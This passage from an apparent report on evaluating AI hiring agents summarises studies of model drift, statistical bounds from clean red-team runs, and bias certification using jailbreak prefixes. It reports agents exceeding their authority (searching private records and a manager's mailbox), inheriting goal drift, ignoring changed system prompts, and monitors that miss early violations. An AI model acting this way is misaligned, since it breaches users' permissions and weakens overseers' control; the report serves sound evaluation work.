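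An update is the likely cause, because OpenAI can point that name at a new version. However, the evidence for an update is the change in behaviour itself. The August results also came from SpiralBench's own earlier run, and Kirgis and colleagues had adapted the benchmark, so a difference in procedure may have contributed. GPT-4o is a partial control, because its behaviour stayed roughly level over the same period and a general change in procedure would probably have affected it too.

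Testing a model through different interfaces can also produce differences that look like drift. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the connection that software uses, as in the ChatGPT interface, even though OpenAI offers the API model name tested specifically so that people can evaluate the chat model. A firm that tested a model through the chat interface one month and the API the next could mistake this difference for the effect of an update.

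### An effect that fell to zero and came back

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a more dramatic change under a pinned model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In each round of the experiment, an agent picks one of 11 answering strategies, such as using analogies or citing evidence, and GPT-4o judges its answer against one written under a fixed strategy. If the agent's answer wins, the agent becomes more likely to reuse the strategy it chose.

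Liu measured whether habits from one kind of task carry over to another. Let *w*₁ be the agent's mix of strategies after training on the second task alone, and *w*₂ its mix after training on the first task and then the second. The coupling coefficient is

γ = ‖*w*₂ − *w*₁‖ ÷ ‖*w*₁‖,

which is the distance between the two mixes, divided by the size of *w*₁. Zero means that the earlier training made no difference.

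In eight runs in May 2026, the coefficient ranged from 0.74 to 1.74 and averaged 1.18. When Liu repeated the procedure in June, it was zero in all eight runs. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but inferred this from the results rather than from any statement by OpenAI.

Other evidence in the paper makes a fault at least as plausible as a change to the model. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary's server, which could have malfunctioned or passed requests to a different model. On 27 June, Liu tested the same named version through another intermediary, and the effect returned, at 1.25 over five runs. OpenAI might have changed the model and then reversed the change, but a temporary fault would produce the same pattern.

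The zeros are suspicious because the agent picks strategies at random, so even a judge with no preferences should leave small differences between the two mixes. If the judge's verdicts had stopped reaching the agent, the mixes would never have changed and every coefficient would be exactly zero. Liu treated zeros in another GPT-4o test in the same paper as a data artefact and excluded them. The difference between May and June is highly statistically significant, which rules out chance, but it could come from either a new model or a broken connection.

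The invented hiring firm could guard against this kind of mistake by including a few applications with obvious answers in every test. If the agent suddenly gave all of them the same decision, the firm would check the connection before blaming the model. It should also repeat any surprising result a few days later, directly through the provider if possible.

In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure had changed without notice, but a single different result could easily be ordinary variation.

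### A partial change under a pinned name

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found that one component of the bias halved while another held steady, even though the pinned Claude model name stayed the same. Detecting this required a test that measured the components separately.

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether it approves of an action may actually approve, or it may favour the word "yes" or the option printed first. Huang varied the wording, order and labels of the options independently across 20 moral dilemmas to separate these causes. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last.

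The model's policy on when to reason before answering had also changed, even though its pinned name had not. The provider may therefore have changed how it ran the model without changing the weights. This would be enough to affect the answers, since the reasoning setting alone made a large difference in Kaplan's experiments. Retesting is still needed when a model's name is pinned.

Such a change could alter decisions about applicants even if the agent assessed them as before. If the invented agent's prompt asks "Should we reject this applicant?" and the model becomes less inclined to answer "no", the agent would reject more people. The firm could check for this by also asking "Should we advance this applicant?" and counting how often the two answers conflict.

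### Thirty days of testing

Of the repeated tests, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) most clearly separates drift from noise. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. Every day, each configuration received the same prompts twice in succession, in fresh chats, which provided a daily null test.

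The scores for presidential actions ran from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the configuration. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the items each day. Someone who compared only one run per day could have mistaken the effect of shuffling for drift.

For four of the five configurations, the difference then grew by no more than 0.14 points as the interval between runs increased from one day to 25. The fifth, Mistral's, changed abruptly mid-month. Vasilyev found two more abrupt changes in the daily averages.

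| Chatbot | When | What changed | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days from 18 to 24 September | Comments were 16% longer, and reforms received lower scores | On those days the model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Average confidence in scores for actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | Mistral's release notes describe a move to a new interface |
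| Claude Opus 5 | Five days from 15 to 21 September | Scores of zero rose to 8% or 14%, depending on the effort setting, from no more than 2.5% | None, but the episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |

Only the Mistral change is backed by documentation, and Mistral doesn't state which model its new interface uses. It is reasonable to infer that the Sonnet name was applied to a different model or configuration, but a model's account of its own cutoff is unreliable evidence. The cause of the Opus episode is unknown.

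To avoid exaggerating the Opus result, Vasilyev compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days from the release onwards. Testing the five unusual days against the rest would have been biased towards finding a difference, because those days already stood out in the data. The broader comparison diluted the effect, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

These tests used consumer chat services, where the provider controls the system prompt and tools, so an agent built on a pinned model may change less often. The results still show why comparing two tests run a week apart can mislead. A firm that tried its old prompt on Opus 5 on 16 September and its new one on 23 September might have mistaken a change in the service for an effect of the new prompt. Alternating the two prompts on both days would have prevented this.

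### How an agent can change while its weights stay fixed

A model's output depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and an agent's prompt grows as it works. Old instructions and facts remain in the prompt beside newer ones. The agent's past actions also serve as examples. If an agent has just rejected ten applicants with employment gaps, it may reject the eleventh partly because that continues the pattern.

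An agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work can pick up such a pattern by reading the transcript. Stored memory can carry the pattern into later sessions, just as it can carry a planted note.

Outdated information in a conversation can lower a model's score more than the conversation's length does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks such as programming and arithmetic into conversations in which the user revised or withdrew requirements. The average score was 0.778 when the final task came in a single message, but 0.469 when the model had to follow the revisions. The score was 0.734 in a control of equal length, where the user stated the final task first and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed. The extra turns therefore explained only about 0.04 of the 0.31 loss.

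Summarising the conversation didn't reliably help, perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old requirement and the new one. In a test with one model, two summarising tools scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 without a tool. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467.

Suppose a recruiter at the invented firm lowers the experience requirement from two years to one, but the agent still sometimes applies the old rule. If people with less experience are more common in one group, that group will lose more places. The firm could test for this by submitting the same applications in a fresh session that starts with the new rule and in a session where the rule changes partway through.

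### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agents to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders pressed them to protect the environment. The researchers measured drift from the original goal as

*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) ÷ *B*,

where *S* is the money invested in line with the goal, *M* is the money invested against it, and *B* is the total budget. An agent that invests $80 of a $100 budget in line with the goal and $20 against it scores 0.2.

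Each experiment had ten runs with different stocks and messages. GPT-4o-mini drifted under pressure, but the newer models showed little or no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

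Some agents followed the goal in new decisions without correcting old ones. In a longer experiment, agents were told to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then maximise profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks it had bought. The invented agent might likewise treat new applicants fairly after a correction but leave earlier unfair rejections in place, so a test should include cases already in progress.

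Changing the system prompt during a run didn't always change the goal the agent pursued. When the researchers replaced the profit goal with the environmental one after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. A firm that removes an unfair instruction should therefore start a new session and check the agent's stored notes.

The repeated runs make it unlikely that the main differences are due to chance, although many models' results varied widely from run to run. In the first handover experiment, every model received the same transcript, so a different transcript might have caused more or less drift. A firm running a similar test should also hand over a transcript in which the first agent kept to its goal, because taking over from another model could itself change behaviour. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings may not hold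 for current models.

Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, running each experiment five times. The system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while patient deaths and messages from administrators put pressure on them to consider medical need. The drift score was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient came first, against the prompt's rule. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first in the queue and the other last, two of the four pairs are in the wrong order and the drift score is 0.5.

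Most models drifted little. Even after inheriting a transcript that had drifted, all but Qwen3-235B largely returned to the original rule. But a low drift score here means that the agent kept putting insured patients first, whatever their condition. An agent can be consistently unfair, so measuring drift can't replace measuring fairness.

### Exceeding authority during a task

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean that an agent exceeds its authority while carrying out an ordinary request. In the paper's example, an agent asked only to draft a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra material. An agent might do this from its first day, so drift in this sense is not necessarily a change over time.

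One study used 648 tasks in seven fields, each with a permitted route to the result and a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. A program compared the agents' tool calls with a list of violations. Across 25,207 runs of 13 models, the six models that completed at least 90% of tasks broke the rules in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models did so in fewer than 18%, but they completed far fewer tasks.

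The violations were usually avoidable, since 86% of the tasks analysed had at least one run that succeeded without any. The most common violation was collecting more data than the task required, typically in the first half of a run. Agents tended to go beyond the requested task or the permitted time later. A monitor that checked only the final steps would therefore miss many violations.

Each model's overall violation rate varied little when the researchers ran the tasks four times, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. Noise between runs would therefore be unlikely to explain a rise from 50% to 60% between two versions of an agent.

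These rates probably overstate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. The researchers kept a task only if an agent broke the rules in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models used in those trials, later had the highest violation rate. A human reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

A lower violation rate can also mean that the agent is doing less. Moving Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to a scaffold that planned before acting cut its violation rate from 61% to 8%, but among runs without violations, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. If an update stopped the invented agent from making unauthorised searches, the firm would need to check that the agent still verified certificates.

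The benchmark doesn't cover shared memory or behaviour that persists between sessions, so it can't show whether an agent exceeds its authority more often as its notes accumulate.

### What a combined index can hide

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes monitoring groups of agents with a single figure, the Agent Stability Index:

*ASI* = 0.30*R* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*C* + 0.20*B*.

*R* represents the consistency of responses, *T* the use of tools, *C* coordination between agents, and *B* other behaviour such as errors and the need for human intervention. Each is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline. The index triggers an alarm if it is below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

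Rath reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drifted. All 847 workflows behind these figures were simulated, as were the observation periods of up to 18 months. The results follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

The index can also miss a complete change in one area. If *T* fell from 1 to 0 while the other three stayed at 1, the index would be exactly 0.75. That is not below the threshold, so it would not trigger an alarm.

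A smaller change would be even less visible. Suppose the invented agent stops checking certificates for one group, and one of the three tool measures falls from 1 to 0.4. The index falls by 0.25 × 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.05, to 0.95. None of the 12 measures compares groups, so the index wouldn't show which group was affected. Adding a fairness measure with a weight of 10% wouldn't solve the problem, because the index could still be 0.90 if that measure fell to 0. Each important measure therefore needs its own alarm and noise floor.

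The baseline is also small. If an agent advances half of all applicants in the long run, the share in a sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Later applicants may also differ from earlier ones, so a change in the agent's decisions doesn't prove that the agent has changed.

To separate these explanations, the invented firm could save copies of its agent's memory at several points and run the same matched applications with each copy. The results might be:

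| Memory | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 48% | 46% | 2 points |
| After 100 applicants | 48% | 45% | 3 points |
| After 500 applicants | 50% | 41% | 9 points |

If repeated runs with the same memory give gaps that differ by up to two points, the increase after 100 applicants could be noise, but the increase after 500 probably isn't. The firm could then remove groups of notes and rerun the test to find which ones caused the increase.

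### How much of this evidence concerns social bias

Little of this evidence concerns unequal treatment of social groups. Kirgis and colleagues studied responses to delusions, Liu studied a judge's preferences between answering strategies, and Huang studied how wording affects moral judgements. The emergency-room experiment involves unequal treatment, but it measures whether agents follow a discriminatory instruction, not whether they discriminate on their own.

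Vasilyev cites several projects that track political bias, which is closer to the subject of this report. Cen and co-authors (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found gradual drift as well as sudden changes, only some of which coincided with known updates. Nogueira and co-authors (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks. They found a small shift to the right, often when a new model came out, and more hedging over time. Aksoy and co-authors (2026) propose a framework for tracking political biases across releases.

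A model's political answers and its treatment of job applicants could change separately, as the components of bias did in Huang's study, so a shift in the first doesn't show a shift in the second. These studies also don't show how much hiring bias typically changes between releases, so the invented firm would have to measure that for its own agent.

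## How much a clean result proves

Suppose the invented firm attacks its agent and finds no failures. The agent may still fail sometimes, because one that fails once in a thousand decisions will usually pass a few hundred tests. But a clean result can rule out high failure rates, and the tester can calculate which ones.

### From 300 clean runs to a 1% bound

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the probability that it passes *n* runs in a row is

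(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), and one that fails 5% of the time has about a one in five million chance. A clean result over 300 runs would therefore be surprising from any agent that fails more than 1% of the time.

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05.

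For 300 runs this gives 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this shortcut to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
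| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If the invented agent made 10,000 decisions a day, 300 clean runs would be compatible with anything from zero to about 100 failures a day. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the chance that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time.

The bound applies only to decisions like the ones in the test. If all 300 runs used forged reference letters and 200 of the day's applications contain one, the bound allows about two failures among those 200 and doesn't cover the other 9,800.

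The 1% bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses a fifth of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the firm then rewrote the system prompt, it would need new cases to support a new bound. A clean result on the same 300 cases would not be enough, because its developers would have chosen the new prompt because it fixed one of them.

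### 300 runs from 30 templates

Testers who need 300 attacks are more likely to write 30 templates and fill in each one ten ways, for example by changing the name of the official who signs a letter, than to write every attack from scratch. An agent that resists one version of a template will probably resist the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine new attacks would.

In the extreme case, each template either always works or never does, so 300 runs of 30 templates give only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the bound is 9.5%. Suppose that 5% of the templates a tester might write would defeat the invented agent every time. A set of 300 different templates would almost certainly include at least one of them, but a set of 30 would miss them all 21% of the time.

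Most tests fall somewhere between complete independence and this extreme. A standard correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of runs per template and ρ measures how similar the results from one template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 300 runs from 30 templates:

| ρ | Effective number of runs | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
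| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide, because statisticians designed it for variances, not zero-failure bounds. A better method is to model how the failure rate varies between templates.

The tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because every run has the same outcome. The hypothetical firm would have to estimate it from earlier tests in which some attacks worked, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

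Sampling several responses to each prompt raises the same problem. In Kaur's example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. The published figures therefore give a failure rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not per response, the rate users would experience.

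### Weighing a clean sheet against one failure

An upper bound shows which failure rates remain plausible. Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's opinion of a system. The calculation compares a risky system, which fails at a given rate, with a safer one, which fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is risky, divided by its probability if the system is safer. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

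AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, a risky system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.5% chance of passing every prompt, while a safer system that fails half as often has a 7.4% chance. The likelihood ratio of risky to safer is therefore 0.07. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should, after a clean result, put the chance that the system is risky at about 7%.

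If the risky system fails only 0.1% of the time, it has a 59% chance of a clean result and the safer system has a 77% chance, so the ratio is 0.77. The same person should lower their estimate of the chance that the system is risky only from 50% to 44%. Even if the safer system never failed, the ratio would be 0.59, and the result would still be weak evidence.

The table compares a clean sheet with a single failure in the same 520 prompts.

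| Failure rate of the risky system | A clean sheet favours | One failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The safer system, 14 to 1 | The safer system, 7 to 1 |
| 0.5% | The safer system, 3.7 to 1 | The safer system, 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | The safer system, 1.3 to 1 | The risky system, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | The safer system, 1.03 to 1 | The risky system, 1.9 to 1 |

A system that fails 1% of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure can be reassuring because it suggests that the true rate is lower. When failures are rare, both systems being compared will usually show no failures, and a failure is more informative.

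The two results carry equal weight when the risky system's failure rate is approximately

ln(1 ÷ *r*) ÷ 2*n*(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the safer system's failure rate as a share of the risky system's. With *r* at 0.5 and 520 prompts, the crossing point is 0.133%. Below that rate, one failure outweighs a clean sheet. Above it, the clean sheet is stronger evidence. At twice that rate, 0.267%, one failure is no evidence either way, and at higher rates it favours the safer system. Kaur's finding that a clean sheet carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure at a 1% rate therefore compares two results that both point towards safety.

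These ratios concern how often a system fails, not whether it can fail at all, which one reproducible failure would settle.

### Failures too rare for an affordable test

The number of clean runs needed rises as failures become rarer. To bring the likelihood ratio down to a chosen threshold *τ*, a tester needs approximately

*n* = −ln *τ* ÷ *p*(1 − *r*)

clean runs, where *p* is the risky system's failure rate. Kaur's exact figures, again with *r* at 0.5, are:

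| Change in the odds that the system is risky | 1% failure rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the failure rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. The limit is a judgement about cost, so a cheaper test would lower this threshold.

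The threshold should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the tester should require a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean runs at a 1% failure rate but more than 92,000 at 0.01%.

Below the boundary, Kaur advises relying on evidence other than a larger benchmark. The invented firm could make some rare failures impossible. For example, its control code could block the "reject" command for anyone with a verified certificate and two years' experience, and refer their applications to a recruiter.

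### Attacks that fail on every kind of agent

A clean result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe agent would have been more likely to fail. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a test procedure finds a failure in an unsafe system, and *q*₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. After *n* clean repetitions, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1. Suppose a hidden command hijacks 90% of hiring agents, whether or not they treat ethnic groups equally. If the command fails against the invented agent, the firm has learned something about the agent's resistance to hijacking but nothing about whether it is fair.

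Kaur illustrates the difference with made-up rates. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable system as against an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one such failure, at a 0.1% failure rate. If a second campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. The success rate against unsafe systems is the same for both campaigns, so it doesn't show by itself how much evidence a clean result provides.

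The calculation treats a whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each in response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial must start over with a different attacker, or at least a new random starting point, and without notes from the first.

In practice, nobody knows *q*₁ and *q*₀ exactly. To estimate *q*₁, the invented firm could instruct a copy of its agent to favour one ethnic group, then count how often the red team detects the bias. To estimate *q*₀, it could have the team attack a copy that never receives names or other cues to ethnicity, then count how often the team reports bias, since any such report would be a false alarm.

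A few control runs aren't enough to estimate *q*₁ precisely. Suppose the team detects planted bias in nine of ten campaigns and raises false alarms in 10% of campaigns without it. This suggests that *q*₁ is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At 55%, a clean campaign would give a ratio of one to two instead of one to nine. Planted bias may also be cruder than real bias and so easier to find, which would make the test look better than it is.

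The formulas also treat the test cases as a random sample of the inputs that matter. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. But a tester can't use a clean result on one kind of input to set an upper limit on the failure rate for another without evidence that the two are alike.

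### Certificates for unequal treatment

Statistical certification avoids some of this uncertainty by defining the inputs precisely before the test. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply it to matched sets of prompts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a matched set, such as an unfinished sentence about somebody's profession, with one version about a man and one about a woman.
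2. Draw a random prefix from a defined distribution and add it to the start of every prompt in the set.
3. Submit the prompts separately and have a program judge whether the responses differ in a biased way.
4. Repeat with 50 random prefixes, count the unbiased results, and calculate a 95% interval for the probability of an unbiased result.

The interval comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which extends the zero-failure calculation to tests that find some failures.

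The researchers used three distributions of prefixes. The first consisted of random strings. The second started with a well-known jailbreak, mixed in instructions from other jailbreaks at random, and occasionally replaced a piece of text. The third added random noise to a model's internal numerical representation of a jailbreak, which is possible only with open models.

The table shows results for gender bias, averaged over 250 matched sets.

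| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Certified range with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

The models showed almost no bias without a prefix. GPT-4 resisted the original jailbreak almost every time but did worse against random variations on it. A fixed test would have missed this weakness. All five models are now outdated, so their scores are mainly useful for demonstrating the method.

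Even the best certificate doesn't rule out bias. If all 50 results for a matched set are unbiased, the lower bound on the share of unbiased responses is 93%, so the model could still respond unequally to as many as 7% of prefixes. Each certificate also covers only one matched set. Among 250 intervals with 95% confidence, about 12 could miss the true value.

The guarantee applies only to that distribution, judge and version. A prefix that the procedure would draw once in a million times might produce bias every time, and an attacker could use it. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. The judge for gender bias agreed with people in only 76% of cases, and it could count a refusal to answer as unbiased.

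A new version needs a new certificate because training can change bias as well as ability. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a standard form of training made models more helpful but also more sensitive to irrelevant demographic details. This increased sensitivity came partly from the model that scored answers during training, which also reacted to those details. The study also found failures in open-ended responses that multiple-choice tests missed, so a certificate for an agent's yes-or-no decisions wouldn't cover its emails.

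*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such specifications. The tester draws a graph of possible situations and states how likely each part is to appear. The program then samples parts of the graph independently and turns them into prompts. One application of the method showed with 95% confidence that the small model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a defined set of attacks. A certificate can therefore show that a system is unsafe, as well as set an upper bound on how unsafe it might be.

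The language can express the earlier bias certificates. Other researchers have certified how agents select tools. The invented firm's graph might contain job histories, employment gaps, reference letters and names. The firm would sample 300 applications, submit each under two names, and bound the probability that the decisions differ.

That bound would include noise. In the firm's null test, 6% of decisions changed between identical runs, so even an unbiased agent could not get a bound much below 6%. To account for this, the firm would have to certify pairs of identical applications in the same way and compare the two results.

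### Failures of a kind nobody has found

Red teams often stop when they no longer find anything new, but this may only mean that their method can't find more. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of attacking one model, GPT-OSS-20B, using the same number of queries for each. Experts found 12 confirmed weaknesses, template attacks 18, an existing automated tool 23, and the paper's own search 47. That search was still finding new weaknesses after the other methods had levelled off. Equal numbers of queries may be unfair to the experts, who need more time for each one, but a team that stopped at 12 would have missed most of the known weaknesses.

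If two teams work independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in the invented agent, another finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the weaknesses the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses. Its ten findings therefore suggest a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. If both teams favour the same kinds of attack, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

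Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of failure instead of counting how many kinds remain. Their estimate, which goes back to the statisticians Good and Turing, is

*s* ÷ *n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *s* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose the invented firm reviews 1,000 runs and finds eight kinds of failure that each occurred once. Counting clean runs as one more kind of outcome, the chance that the next run shows an unseen kind of failure is about 0.8%.

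The estimate assumes that future runs come from the same population as the observed ones. If a red team produced the 1,000 runs, the estimate applies to the next red-team run, not the next applicant. It also requires a record of every occurrence of each kind of defect, because a list that includes each kind only once would make them all look rare.

The estimate is slightly too high on average but can be too low in a particular test, so it isn't a high-confidence bound, despite the paper's title. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it reached or exceeded the true value only 53% of the time. The paper tested the method only on simulated data. If the firm's test were completely clean, *s* and the estimate would both be zero, so the zero-failure bound would be a better guide.

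### Extrapolating to rare failures

A model can come close to giving a harmful response even when the one it gives looks safe. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) examined prompts for which the model's most likely opening led to no observed harm. Inspecting up to 100 alternative openings revealed high-risk continuations for 34.5% to 68.1% of these prompts, depending on the model. Some of those openings may be very unlikely in ordinary use, but they show risks that a pass-or-fail record leaves out.

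Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this kind of information to predict failures in much larger samples. They first measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted output, by reading the model's probabilities or by sampling many responses. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

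Suppose the invented firm finds that the riskiest application in 100 has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so the second is 75% of the first. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in applications also reduces the negative logarithm to 75% of its previous value. The riskiest application in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

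When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of misuse tests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in actual use, that they include enough of the rare, high-risk ones, and that attackers don't adapt.

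Other methods extrapolate to more attempts at the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a few attempts at each request and fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the chance of success varies between requests. If α and β are the curve's two parameters and B is the beta function, the predicted success rate over *N* attempts is

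1 − B(α, β + *N*) ÷ B(α, β).

If success rates across requests follow a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, the average chance of at least one success is 5% with one attempt and about 25% with 25 attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, it would be 72% with 25 attempts. This estimate depends on whether the distribution fits, and the method can't make a prediction from a test with no successes.

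For even rarer events, engineers split one small probability into several larger ones. An event with a one-in-100,000 chance might come at the end of five stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next. Measuring the stages separately takes about 100,000 samples, while measuring the event directly with a 10% error takes about ten million. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this technique to jailbreaks by using a safety model's internal representation to score how close each conversation is to a failure.

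The method's estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The tester also has to choose what share of users are attackers, and the 2.6% figure covers only shares of 0.1% or more. The method needs labelled examples of failures that are clearly different from normal conversations, so it can estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs but can't detect a kind that nobody has labelled.

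## What the tests leave out

A larger sample makes a test more precise only about the conditions it includes. If the invented firm tests its agent in English alone, 30,000 clean runs are no better than 300 as evidence of how the agent behaves in Portuguese.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose the firm wants to vary five things: the applicant's ethnic group (six options), the route by which an attack enters (five), the tool it tries to misuse (four), the language (three) and the reasoning setting (two). The routes are the application, the reference letter, the register entry, a memory note and a recruiter's request. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 720 combinations, not counting different wordings of each attack. To bound the failure rate at about 1% for each combination, the firm would need 300 runs without a failure, or 216,000 runs in total.

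If a failure depends on only two conditions, such as a forged register entry and the Portuguese language, the firm needs to test every pair of conditions together at least once, but not every combination. Software engineers call this pairwise testing. The five factors have 155 such pairs. Each case contains ten, and 30 carefully chosen cases can include them all.

Those 30 cases would be a poor test of bias. Each group would appear with each route only once, often with a different tool or language from the other groups, so the firm couldn't tell whether a difference came from the group or from the other conditions. The firm would do better to cover all pairs of the other four factors, which takes 20 cases, and run each case under a name from every group. That makes 120 runs, plus replicates.

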